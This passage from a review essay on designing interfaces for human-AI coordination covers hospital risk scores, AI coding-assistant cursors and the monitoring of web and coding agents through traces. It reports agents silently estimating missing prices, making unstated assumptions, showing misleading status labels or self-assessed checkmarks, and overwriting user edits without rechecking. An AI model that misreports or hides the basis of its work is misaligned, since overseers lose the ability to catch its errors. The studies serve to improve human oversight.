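C10 and C11 both concern explanations. A global explanation (C10) covers how the program works in general, including what data it can use, how it weighs them and when it tends to fail. Jalaeian and colleagues want the display to show which data both the person and the machine have, which only one of them has, and which neither has. The nurse may know that the man in bed 6 takes a drug that keeps his heart rate down. If the program has no access to his prescriptions, it could treat his steady heart rate as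 a good sign. She can correct for this only if she knows which data the program lacks.

Jalaeian and colleagues also suggest letting people change an input and see how the result changes. The nurse could enter an oxygen level of 88 percent and watch the score rise. A designer could use the same feature to look for combinations of readings that make the program fail.

A local explanation (C11) would show which readings the program used to give this patient a score of 8 percent tonight, how it combined them and its level of confidence in the result. Jalaeian and colleagues think this is useful even when the nurse agrees with the score, because seeing the calculation may keep her from accepting the score too soon. When she disagrees, the explanation helps her find where her assessment differs from the program's.

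Under C12, the display should show the current mode, the machine's goals in that mode, how it behaves and what will make it switch. The HOLD label on Asiana flight 214 met only part of this requirement. Suppose the risk program uses continuous readings from bedside monitors by day, but at night relies on values that staff enter every hour. A moon icon would identify the night mode, but a nurse who had not learned what the icon meant would not know that a patient could deteriorate for most of an hour before the score changed.

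C13 is the checklist's version of predictability. The nurse should know roughly what would raise the score, so that she isn't surprised when it jumps from 8 to 60 percent. The heuristic also covers changes to the machine itself. If the supplier retrains the program, the nurse's sense of what "8 percent" usually means may be out of date, even though the display looks the same.

### Revealing a mismatch that the machine can't detect

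C14 is the most ambitious item on the list. It requires a display to reveal how the machine is "misaligned to the world", meaning that its data, model or goals don't fit the actual situation, even when the machine can't detect the mismatch. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the list put this requirement first.

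C14 leaves error detection to the person, since a program can't warn anyone about an error it can't detect. Norman ran into the same difficulty with cockpit warnings. The display has to show the machine's conclusions alongside evidence about the world that doesn't depend on them, so that the person can notice when the two don't match.

For bed 6, the display could plot the readings as they arrived from the monitor and mark the values used in the score. The oxygen line would stop at 1 a.m., while the program's value of 97 percent would continue past the gap. The nurse would see that something was wrong without any warning from the program. The IHMC team gave its robot's operator a similar check by showing laser points from the robot's real arm over the virtual one.

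Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving vehicle with mud on its sensors, whose software mistakes a clear road for one full of obstacles. Someone in the vehicle could see through the windscreen that the road was clear. A remote operator who saw only the software's map of obstacles could not tell whether they were real, and would need at least the raw camera image.

This method depends on independent evidence. If the clip had stayed on the man's finger but given plausible but wrong readings, the graph would have looked normal, and the nurse could have discovered the problem only by going to see him. She would also need the time to look and the knowledge to interpret what she saw.

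An evaluator would learn more about C14 by introducing faults, such as an old reading, a swapped patient record or a missing prescription, and seeing whether nurses notice them. C14 is hard to score by inspecting a screen while everything is working.

### How strongly a machine should assert itself

A machine can also be too forceful about a conclusion that may be wrong. For A5, Jalaeian and colleagues rank seven degrees of assertiveness. In the hospital example they might look like this, from least to most assertive:

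| Degree | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The program stays off the screen |
| Displaying | The screen shows all the readings in the same style |
| Highlighting | The screen marks the rise in breathing rate |
| Recommending | The screen shows a score of 8 percent, or hides patients with low scores |
| Interrupting | A message covers the screen until the nurse acknowledges it |
| Hard stop | The nurse can't continue with her records until she reviews the patient |
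| Takeover | The program changes the patient's treatment itself |

A small green bar with a number looks unobtrusive, but Jalaeian and colleagues class anything that filters information or makes an inference as at least moderately assertive. The nurse can ignore the bar, but once she has seen it she can't assess the patient as if she hadn't. (The boundary isn't entirely clear. A program that highlights one reading has also inferred that the reading matters, but highlighting ranks below recommending.)

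They advise designers to keep assertiveness to the minimum that works, because a misleading interruption does more damage when it is forceful. But people can overlook a signal that is too unassertive, as three pilots did with the HOLD label in the cockpit. A designer has to weigh how often the machine will be wrong against how often people will overlook it when it is right, and the scale doesn't show how to make that trade-off for a particular job.

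A6 sets an upper limit on the scale. People must be able to override the machine, and its output should not overwhelm their judgement. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as a failure to meet the first requirement. The second is harder to meet because an override cannot remove the influence of a number someone has already read.

### GeoHAI: a map of hospital infections

Michael Rayo, who co-wrote the checklist, also worked on GeoHAI, a web application for the specialists who track infections at Ohio State University's medical centre. Hospital-acquired infections affect 3.2 percent of acute care admissions, according to the project's grant summary, Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *GeoHAI*. Rates have fallen overall, but not for transmissible infections such as *Clostridioides difficile* (C. diff), a bacterium that spreads between patients and through contaminated rooms.

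Specialists often look for outbreaks in lists and tables, where it is easy to miss that two patients used the same room a week apart. *Development of an Interactive Application to Visualize the Geographic Location* (Hebert, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that shows the cases on floor plans. The user picks a date and one of 42 floors in six buildings. Each patient appears as a circle, red if the C. diff infection began in hospital and orange if it began outside. Clicking a circle shows the patient's test result and the times they entered and left the room.

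The rooms are shaded by the total hours that patients with C. diff spent there over the past 30, 90 or 365 days. A group of dark rooms at one end of a corridor is the kind of emergent pattern called for in D2. The shading also puts today's cases in the context of past ones (S4), and the user can go from a floor to one patient without leaving the map (P8).

In this form GeoHAI mostly displays data and highlights rooms of interest. It adds up hours, and the specialist decides whether there is an outbreak, so the coordination heuristics have little to apply to. They would have more to apply to in the version described in the project's trial registration, which Syfrah (2022) reproduces. That version includes statistical models that identify clusters of infection and predict which areas are at high risk. A specialist who saw a high-risk warning for a ward would need to know, for example, whether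 the model had accounted for the ward's deep cleaning the day before.

Early usability tests of GeoHAI went well, but they can't show whether it helps specialists and software find outbreaks together. The registered trial has 25 participants and compares infection rates across the health system before GeoHAI was introduced and three months after. It also measures usability and changes in how specialists investigate infections. All the participants use the tool, so if infections fell, the trial could not rule out other causes, such as a new cleaning routine.

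### Testing nurses with good and bad predictions

Rayo, Dane Morey and David Woods ran a much larger experiment on a risk score like the one for bed 6, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They also describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they rated emergency patients high and the others low.

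The experiment had four conditions:

- no help from AI
- a prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, as a percentage
- annotations by the AI on the patient's readings, marking the relevant ones
- both the prediction and the annotations

All four included a chart of the patient's vital signs and lab results, so participants always had evidence they could check the prediction against.

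Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than they had without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other cases without AI. For instance, if they had rated emergencies three points higher than other cases on average, a 100 percent decline would erase that difference, and a larger decline would mean they rated emergencies as less worrying than other cases.

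Adding the annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the patient data they pointed to didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that it "swept everything else away". Annotations without a prediction also helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, but the effects were smaller.

However, no group saw a prediction without the chart, so the experiment doesn't show that the chart was useless. Having the data on the screen was not enough to prevent every mistake, but participants might have done even worse with only the red bar.

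The nurses and the algorithm also had different strengths. Some cases that were difficult for the algorithm were easy for nurses working alone, but a misleading prediction led them to misjudge cases they would otherwise have got right. The researchers found that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. They think this happened because the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, not because participants were lazy or had consciously decided to leave the judgement to the AI.

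An average could easily hide this. Suppose every prediction were either as accurate or as misleading as the extremes in the experiment. If we take the middle of each range, a program would need to be right only about 64 percent of the time for its benefits to outweigh its harms. Many programs could reach that accuracy, and a hospital that looked at average performance would see an improvement while staff missed some emergencies. The average also treats missing an emergency and worrying about a stable patient as equally bad, though missing an emergency is usually much more dangerous.

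The researchers therefore recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reporting the results for each type of case separately. They call this Joint Activity Testing. They also criticise Article 14 of the EU's AI Act for not addressing how AI affects the judgement of the people overseeing it.

#### What this means for the checklist

The results fit A5 well. The prediction was more assertive than the annotations and had a larger effect in both directions. But the two also contained different information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of assertiveness from that of content. A version with the same percentage in small grey type would have helped separate them.

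The results are less encouraging for C14. Jalaeian and colleagues say the best way to reveal a mismatch is to show the machine's output in the context of related information, and the nurses had much of that information in front of them. They lacked some of what the heuristic calls for, such as a clear comparison between the program's interpretation and the patient's actual state, so a better design might have worked. But a designer can't assume that a chart next to a score will be enough. It may help to let nurses form their own opinion from the chart before they see the score, although the experiment didn't test this.

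The annotations covered part of C11, the local explanation, by pointing to relevant data. The study tested far less than the full coordination group, which also includes modes, predictability and what the program could and couldn't know. The researchers also didn't compare a display that followed the checklist with one that followed only Nielsen's. Rayo said that a technology that does well on the heuristics "probably still isn't quite ready" and needs testing with people.

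Participants also couldn't go and look at the patient, so the experiment left out a real safeguard. In interviews for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, critical care nurses said they check AI advice against the monitor and their own assessment at the bedside. One said, "I do not accept it unconditionally." But a low score can affect whether a busy nurse goes to the bedside at all, and people who describe how they check advice may not notice how it has already influenced them.

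### Tool or teammate?

In *Human Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2021) rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace human responsibility, and calls pictures of people shaking hands with robots archaic. He also objects to the word "teammate", arguing in *Hitting the Books* that human teammates are very different from computers and that a machine sold as a teammate may leave its users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers "tele-bots", meaning devices under human control.

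According to SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, he is also concerned that the metaphor encourages designers to imitate human abilities when they could be using what computers do differently. The same article cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that people who treat human-like robots as peers may become attached to them, expect them to take responsibility, or misjudge what the robots are suitable for.

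These are good reasons not to give the risk program a face or call it a colleague, but people still need to coordinate with it. Jalaeian and colleagues define joint activity as more than one agent contributing to a task, so the machine doesn't have to resemble a person. The 777's autothrottle looked nothing like a copilot, but the crew needed to know what it was doing. Someone operating a tele-bot would need the same information about its state, next action and the errors in its data.

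The two sides are close on control. A6 requires automation to follow people's directions and leaves people responsible for the outcome, which is much of what Shneiderman wants. He has also asked whether users could have both the control of a tele-bot and the helpfulness that the word "teammate" suggests. Bruni et al., who build these systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick" instead, but Shneiderman includes that word among the appealing images that designers may fail to live up to.

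Some disagreement remains about what a machine should be allowed to do. Jalaeian and colleagues write that good teammates can direct each other, and Klein's group wanted machines that could negotiate goals with people. If the nurse puts off bed 6, a program built on that idea might argue with her or block her next task until she gives a reason. A program built as a tool would show her the gap in the oxygen readings and leave the decision to her.

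## A programming assistant with a visible cursor

The nurse's risk program showed a number beside her work but did not change the work itself. An AI programming assistant can write in the same file as the programmer, so the programmer also needs to know where it is working. People who edit a document together have the same problem, which researchers were studying in shared editors by the early 1990s.

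### Workspace awareness

In *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces*, Dourish and Bellotti (1992) defined awareness as an understanding of what others are doing that "provides a context for your own activity". They analysed video of four groups of three designers who worked in separate places, planning an unstaffed post office in a shared text editor called ShrEdit. Everyone's text appeared on every screen almost as they typed it, but the designers could not see each other's cursors and complained about this afterwards. ShrEdit had commands for finding another person's place in the document, but the designers found them clumsy and mostly asked each other instead.

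Other systems of the time relied on people to report their own activity, for example in a log of changes. Dourish and Bellotti objected that this makes one person do extra work for the benefit of others and guess what they will need to know. They preferred software that collects the information automatically and displays it in the document. Change bars (marks in the margin beside altered text) can provide this information to people who arrive later.

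*A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001) defines workspace awareness as an up-to-the-moment understanding of another person's interaction with a shared workspace. It covers who is there, what they are doing and where, and what they did earlier. People around a table get most of this without trying, because they see each other's hands move and objects change as someone handles them. In a shared editor, a moving cursor stands in for the hand, and text that appears letter by letter shows the object changing.

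The framework leaves out knowledge of the future, because software can record what people do but can only guess what they will do next. Workspace awareness is therefore closer to observability than to predictability.

*Heuristic Evaluation of Groupware Based on the Mechanics of Collaboration* (Baker, Greenberg and Gutwin, 2001) turned this research into eight heuristics for group software, because Nielsen's list had none for problems specific to teamwork. They cover speech, gestures, the information people's bodies give off, the information objects give off, protection from other people's changes, moving between separate and joint work, coordinating actions, and making contact.

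Three of Baker and colleagues' recommendations apply directly to an AI that edits text. Everyone should be able to see everyone else's cursor. The software should show the intermediate steps of a change as well as the result, because people easily miss instant changes. When the document is too big for the screen, a small overview should show where everyone is working. Baker and colleagues had tried the heuristics only on one drawing program, which they inspected themselves.

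### Codellaborator

Codellaborator is an experimental code editor with an assistant built on GPT-4. Pu, Lazaro and colleagues designed it to study unrequested help (*Assistance or Disruption?*, 2025). Six events can trigger the assistant, such as the programmer running the program or pasting in several lines. The language model then receives the surrounding code and chooses from a short list of actions, which usually includes doing nothing. If the programmer ignores an offer that followed 30 seconds of inactivity, the assistant waits for a full minute of inactivity before making the next such offer. Starting a message to the assistant cancels whatever it was about to do, but typing in the file doesn't, so that both can edit at once.

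The assistant has its own mouse cursor and caret, the mark that shows where text will go. To rewrite a function, it selects the old lines, deletes them and types the new ones. A bubble beside the cursor shows the assistant's status, such as "Writing code...", and a purple highlight marks new code for five seconds. Programmers can also attach a conversation to a line of code. The assistant sorts earlier messages by topic and moves them next to the code they concern.

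A language model doesn't need to move a pointer across the screen, but Pu and colleagues gave the cursor human-like movements so that people could follow the work. The cursor accurately shows where an edit is happening, but not which lines the model used to decide on the edit.

### The study of 18 programmers

Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small Python programs, using a different version of the assistant for each program and taking up to 30 minutes per program. One version responded only to requests. Another also offered help and edited code unprompted. The full version added a cursor, a status bubble and attached conversations to these abilities.

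| Average | On request only | Unprompted, invisible | Unprompted, visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read and interpret each response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Disruption (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the AI's actions (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Felt like a tool, not a partner (1 to 7) | 5.67 | 4.17 | 3.61 |

Pu and colleagues conclude that unprompted help made programmers more efficient, but the students didn't finish sooner. The students completed 50 of the 54 tasks, in about 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between versions. When the assistant took the initiative, they spent less time interpreting each response but not significantly less time expressing what they wanted, although several said the request-only version took more effort.

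The paper also says that visible presence reduced disruption and improved awareness. The averages point that way, but the statistical tests don't establish either claim. Both unprompted versions were significantly more disruptive than the request-only one, and the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.131). For awareness, the only pairwise difference to survive correction for multiple comparisons was between the invisible version and the request-only one. (The paper gives p < 0.001 for this, but its test statistic, Z = 2.5, corresponds to about 0.04 after correction. The result is still significant, only less impressive.)

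So the study shows that people are less aware of what an assistant is doing when it acts unprompted and invisibly, but not that a cursor restores their awareness. With 18 participants, it could easily have missed a real improvement, and a difference of 1.27 points on a seven-point scale would be worth having. But the full version also had the attached conversations, so even a significant result would not have isolated the effect of the cursor. The measures are also self-ratings, which can differ a good deal from what people actually know.

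The version with the least to display got the highest awareness score. The students knew what that assistant was doing because it did almost nothing they hadn't asked for.

In interviews, eight participants said the presence features helped them follow the assistant. One liked seeing which part of the file it was focusing on, and another said it was clear whose turn it was to write. Pu and colleagues report that four others found the presence distracting, although the paper identifies only three of them. Two more thought it took up too much of the screen.

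The survey found no significant difference in people's sense of control. But in interviews, six participants worried about relying too heavily on unprompted help, and one described "fighting against the AI" over how to plan the program. Several said they understood less of the finished code. Nobody tested this, so it isn't clear how much understanding they lost or whether the cursor affected this.

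### When to offer help

The assistant made 398 unprompted interventions in the study. Participants engaged with 53 percent of them and ignored 35 percent, and the remaining 12 percent were disruptions, in which someone stopped to look and found nothing useful. The trigger mattered a great deal:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Pasting more than one line | Participants engaged 73% of the time |
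| Writing a comment, then starting a new line | 69%, although some comments were private notes |
| Running the program | 67% |
| Finishing a block of code | Participants ignored about half |
| Keeping code selected for 15 seconds | Some people select code out of habit, to focus on it |
| Doing nothing for 30 seconds | Participants were often thinking hard |

Pu and colleagues had chosen inactivity as a sign of low mental workload, but it was closer to a sign of high workload. Running a program is a better sign of low workload because the programmer has just finished something and is waiting for a result. Interruptions disrupted people 18 times while they were writing code they had already planned, but only four times while they were debugging.

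A field study found a similar pattern in professional work. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 developers an assistant that suggested improvements to their code during five days of their normal jobs. The developers opened 52 percent of the suggestions that came after a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. When the assistant offered an alternative to an edit the developers had just rejected, they dismissed it 62 percent of the time. One said these offers felt "like advertisement".

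Well-timed advice can still be poor, and only 27 percent of the developers rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) distinguishes between an event that prompts the software to check whether help is needed and the conditions that determine whether it should comment. A commit is a good time to check, but often there will be nothing worth saying.

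### AI cursors in shared documents

Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, ran a cleaner test of the cursor. They divided 48 people into three groups of 16 and had each person write a short opinion piece about smartphones. The first group got AI suggestions only on request, the second got them unprompted, and the third got them unprompted from an AI with a visible cursor that typed each suggestion character by character.

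On a questionnaire about the AI as a partner, the groups averaged 76, 65 and 77 points. The invisible, unprompted version scored lowest, as it did in the awareness scores for Codellaborator. The gain from adding the cursor was borderline (p = 0.05) and was one of 15 comparisons. The questionnaire also measured opinions of the AI rather than knowledge of what it was doing.

The interviews give better evidence that the cursor helped people coordinate. One writer said they could see the AI working on one section and carry on in another, which is what the designers using ShrEdit had wanted. But people also stopped mid-sentence to see what the AI would do, or felt that it was watching them. One felt chased by the cursor and pressured to type faster.

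The cursor motion they were reacting to was simulated. When the AI had no suggestion to make, software moved its cursor forward, made it fidget or had it jump elsewhere, following rules based on how eight colleagues had behaved as editors. Writers thought the AI was reading. One of them noticed that the version without a cursor must have been reading the whole text as well. Simulated reading is worse than no cursor if a writer concludes that the AI has checked a paragraph because the cursor passed over it.

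Team members also need to know about each other's use of AI. *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026) points out that in Google Docs and Overleaf, co-writers can't see when a colleague is prompting the built-in AI, what the prompt was or which text came from it. It proposes an indicator for each of these.

*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025) describes an editor whose AI agents reply in the document's comments instead of showing a cursor. Unlike a cursor, a comment stays in place until someone has time to read it. The agents never edit the text, and everyone on the team can see them, their tasks and their answers. Thirty people in 14 teams used the editor for a week. They fitted the agents into their existing habits of authorship and control, and didn't treat them as team members.

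### When the agent is faster than the reader

A cursor probably stops being useful once an agent edits many files faster than a person can follow, though none of these studies tested this directly. Codellaborator handled a single Python file. Gutwin and Greenberg wrote about groups of two to five people at a shared surface, and contrasted such work with flying a jet, where there is more information than the pilot can take in. A programmer working with a fast agent is closer to the pilot's situation.

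*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions with coding agents that contained more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or running a command. A cursor that jumped between files at that rate would show little more than that the agent was busy. Slowing it down wouldn't help, because at ten characters a second, an agent would need 20 minutes to type 300 lines of 40 characters, and the programmer would have to watch.

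Many agents also don't run in an editor where a cursor could appear. Of the coding agents whose source code *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examines, only one runs as an extension to a code editor. The rest run from a command line or on a server.

Presence can still work at a coarser scale. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cursor with a map of the project, divided by function into modules, with a target of no more than eight. A module blinks while the agent reads or edits its files. Modules that the agent has changed stay highlighted until the programmer's next request, so the programmer doesn't have to be watching when a change happens. This is much like the overview that Baker and colleagues recommended, combined with change bars.

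Sixteen developers tried it, half with the map and half with only a chat panel. Everyone completed all three tasks, and the groups scored about the same on a test of their understanding of the features they had built (medians of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16). The chat-only group slowed by a median of 4.5 minutes on the later tasks, while the map group kept roughly the same pace. The map group also trusted the agent slightly less.

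One developer using the map lost track of the agent during its long stretches of independent work, and another couldn't inspect the map while it rearranged itself after a change. All eight people who used the map admitted to accepting at least some changes without really checking them. A language model draws the map and assigns files to modules, so its mistakes could make the wrong module blink.

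A simple status label can be wrong as well. *Omo Theia*, a code editor released in November 2026, shows each project as a room with desks where agents work. *Omo* (2026), which describes the editor, reports that a label in the system still showed "working" after the agent had finished. It advises treating a status as a reason to look, and putting the changed files one step away from the status.

All these displays inform the person about the agent, but people working around a table keep track of each other. *SWE-Touch* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2026) tested whether coding agents keep track of the user's changes by inserting plausible edits, as if from a user, that conflicted with the agent's task. The agents often failed to take proper account of these edits. Some kept the conflicting code, and others replaced it without re-examining the project or testing the result. A programmer who changes a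 line while an agent is working should therefore check afterwards what the agent did with it.

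## Web and data-analysis agents: reviewing a record of the agent's steps

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions. It may spend several minutes or hours searching websites or analysing data, and its user usually does something else in the meantime. A moving cursor doesn't help her while she isn't watching, so when she comes back she has to rely on a trace, the record the interface shows her of the agent's steps and any stated reasons for them.

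Traces, or records of an agent's steps, are already common. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent systems and listed showing the agent's thoughts, plans and actions as one of six design patterns that regulators could require. They cautioned that a trace's usefulness depends on how faithfully its stated reasoning reflects what drove the agent, and that a trace can contain too little detail to support oversight or too much to read. Later experiments found that people can read a trace, find it sensible and accept a wrong answer.

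### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research system whose agent can browse the web, run code and work with files. The user can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the browser at any time. The agent asks for approval before doing anything irreversible.

One side of the screen shows the trace as text. It begins with the task and the plan, followed by each action and the agent's reason for it. The user can collapse a group of actions into a short summary. The other side shows the browser live while the agent works and keeps a series of screenshots for later. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes, it adds a final answer with a summary of how it got there. These features roughly cover the first two levels of the SAT model, which are what the system is doing and why.

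*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people catch an agent's mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew about AI agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, because people who use slow agents tend to do other things while they wait. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could change the plan, step in and try again, but the final result was still wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

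### The aquarium passes

The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned to visit four times in a year. To answer the question, the agent had to find the prices of daily tickets and annual passes, multiply the cost of one visit by four, and subtract the cost of the passes. A reader who skimmed a trace of these steps would notice nothing odd.

The most common mistake was in the youth price. In six attempts the agent couldn't find this price, so it estimated one and carried on. An estimate $5 too high would make the saving $20 too high for each child who needed a ticket, even though the arithmetic was correct. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of those three got the right answer.

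The agent also made some debatable choices. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to handle it differently, by using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The aquarium also charged Washington state residents a separate price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Two participants found out about this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

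These assumptions seem to have depended partly on the website's layout. The agent consistently treated the user as a non-resident on the aquarium's site, where residents had to tick a box, and as a resident on the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which listed all its prices on one page.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when the answer seemed unlikely. They found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they returned to it after working on something else. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent wasn't using the official aquarium website.

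### Three shorter designs

For the second study, the researchers designed three ways of summarising a trace:

- **Flowchart.** Boxes and arrows show the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation.** A short text gives the answer and a justification, and underlined phrases open the screenshots that support them.
- **Specification.** A checklist shows which requirements the answer meets, followed by a list of assumptions the agent made.

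For the aquarium task, a specification might list "price covers four visits" as a requirement and "the family does not live in Washington" as an assumption. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand from real runs of the agent, so the study tested how useful such summaries would be if software could produce them.

Participants judged whether finished answers were correct. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study. For each design, they saw three answers, two of which were wrong, and they could always open the full trace. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

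| Design | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable or that they would have done much the same. The flowchart encourages this reasoning because a box labelled "find the youth price" would look the same whether the agent had read the price on the aquarium's website or guessed it. The presence of evidence reassured other participants, although they didn't always look at all of it. One pointed out that a reader who follows the citations retraces the agent's path, and so won't find a better source that the agent never opened.

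Participants liked being able to see from the specification that the agent had failed to find something, and several praised its list of assumptions. But the specification took longer to use, and some people found it hard to connect a list of requirements with what the agent had done. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

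These figures are only suggestive because participants used each design on different tasks, some of which may have been easier. The study also didn't measure accuracy with the original trace alone. On average, participants ranked the original trace last for overall preference but first for helping them check an answer.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study compared a new interface with a reconstruction of the original. The new version kept the full trace and added a specification below it. Each requirement in the specification had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking an icon took the user to the relevant text or screenshot.

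Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each interface. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser to check anything.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages relative to how much individual scores vary:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with old interface) / standard deviation

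J is a correction that makes the result slightly smaller when there are few scores. For example, when participants correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

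| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge, when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The first two intervals include zero, so the new interface may not have affected speed or accuracy. The third barely excludes zero. For time and confidence, the calculation also treats every answer as independent, although each participant gave several, so those intervals are probably too narrow.

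The small gain in accuracy, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37, is even less encouraging than it looks because the new interface does not seem to have helped people catch more errors. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the two additional correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the old one. People who missed an error were also more confident when they used the new interface.

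The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly concluded that it was met. One participant said the interface gave no degree of confidence and just seemed completely sure. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss mistakes elsewhere.

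The browser may have hidden some of the new design's benefit. Many participants redid the task themselves, which would have made the results for the two interfaces more alike. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

### Checking the wrong thing

People can also miss an error even after testing for one. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a coding agent because the researchers could determine objectively whether its work was correct.

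Thirty-six participants each used the agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two failed the tests supplied with the task, and two had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed those tests. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart activity.

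Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, 43 remained at the end. In 34 of those 43 cases, participants rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

One task was to add up a customer's charges. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily expose this, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't have exposed it either. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each defect:

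| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk that was specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two other defects without this kind of targeted checking. The most common failure was checking something irrelevant. Many people reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five cases the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't realise what it meant, as happened to some pilots with mode labels.

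The gaze data didn't offer a simple way to tell who was checking properly. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it, but the pattern was reversed among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish the two outcomes either. Time was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, although part of that difference may be the time it takes to fix something. People who succeeded also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

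A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a solution that had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Participants improved from 28 percent in the first half of the experiment to 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could account for some of the improvement.

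An "all tests passed" line in a trace would be more useful if it also listed the untested requirements. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar but haven't tried it.

### Showing the choices that the user left open

A reviewer can't check an assumption she hasn't thought of. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "task-valid" result, which satisfies the request as written, from a "user-valid" one, which suits the person who made it. In the paper's example, a teacher asks for the cost of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent gives a correct price for state residents, but some of the children live elsewhere. The teacher has no reason to mention this, because she doesn't know that it affects the price. A more capable agent might make the same choice, because the request doesn't say where the children live.

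Sidecar and Agentic Path Maps let the agent continue without asking about every such choice, so the user doesn't spend her time answering questions. Both show her what the agent chose, but Sidecar does so during the run and the path maps do so afterward.

#### Sidecar

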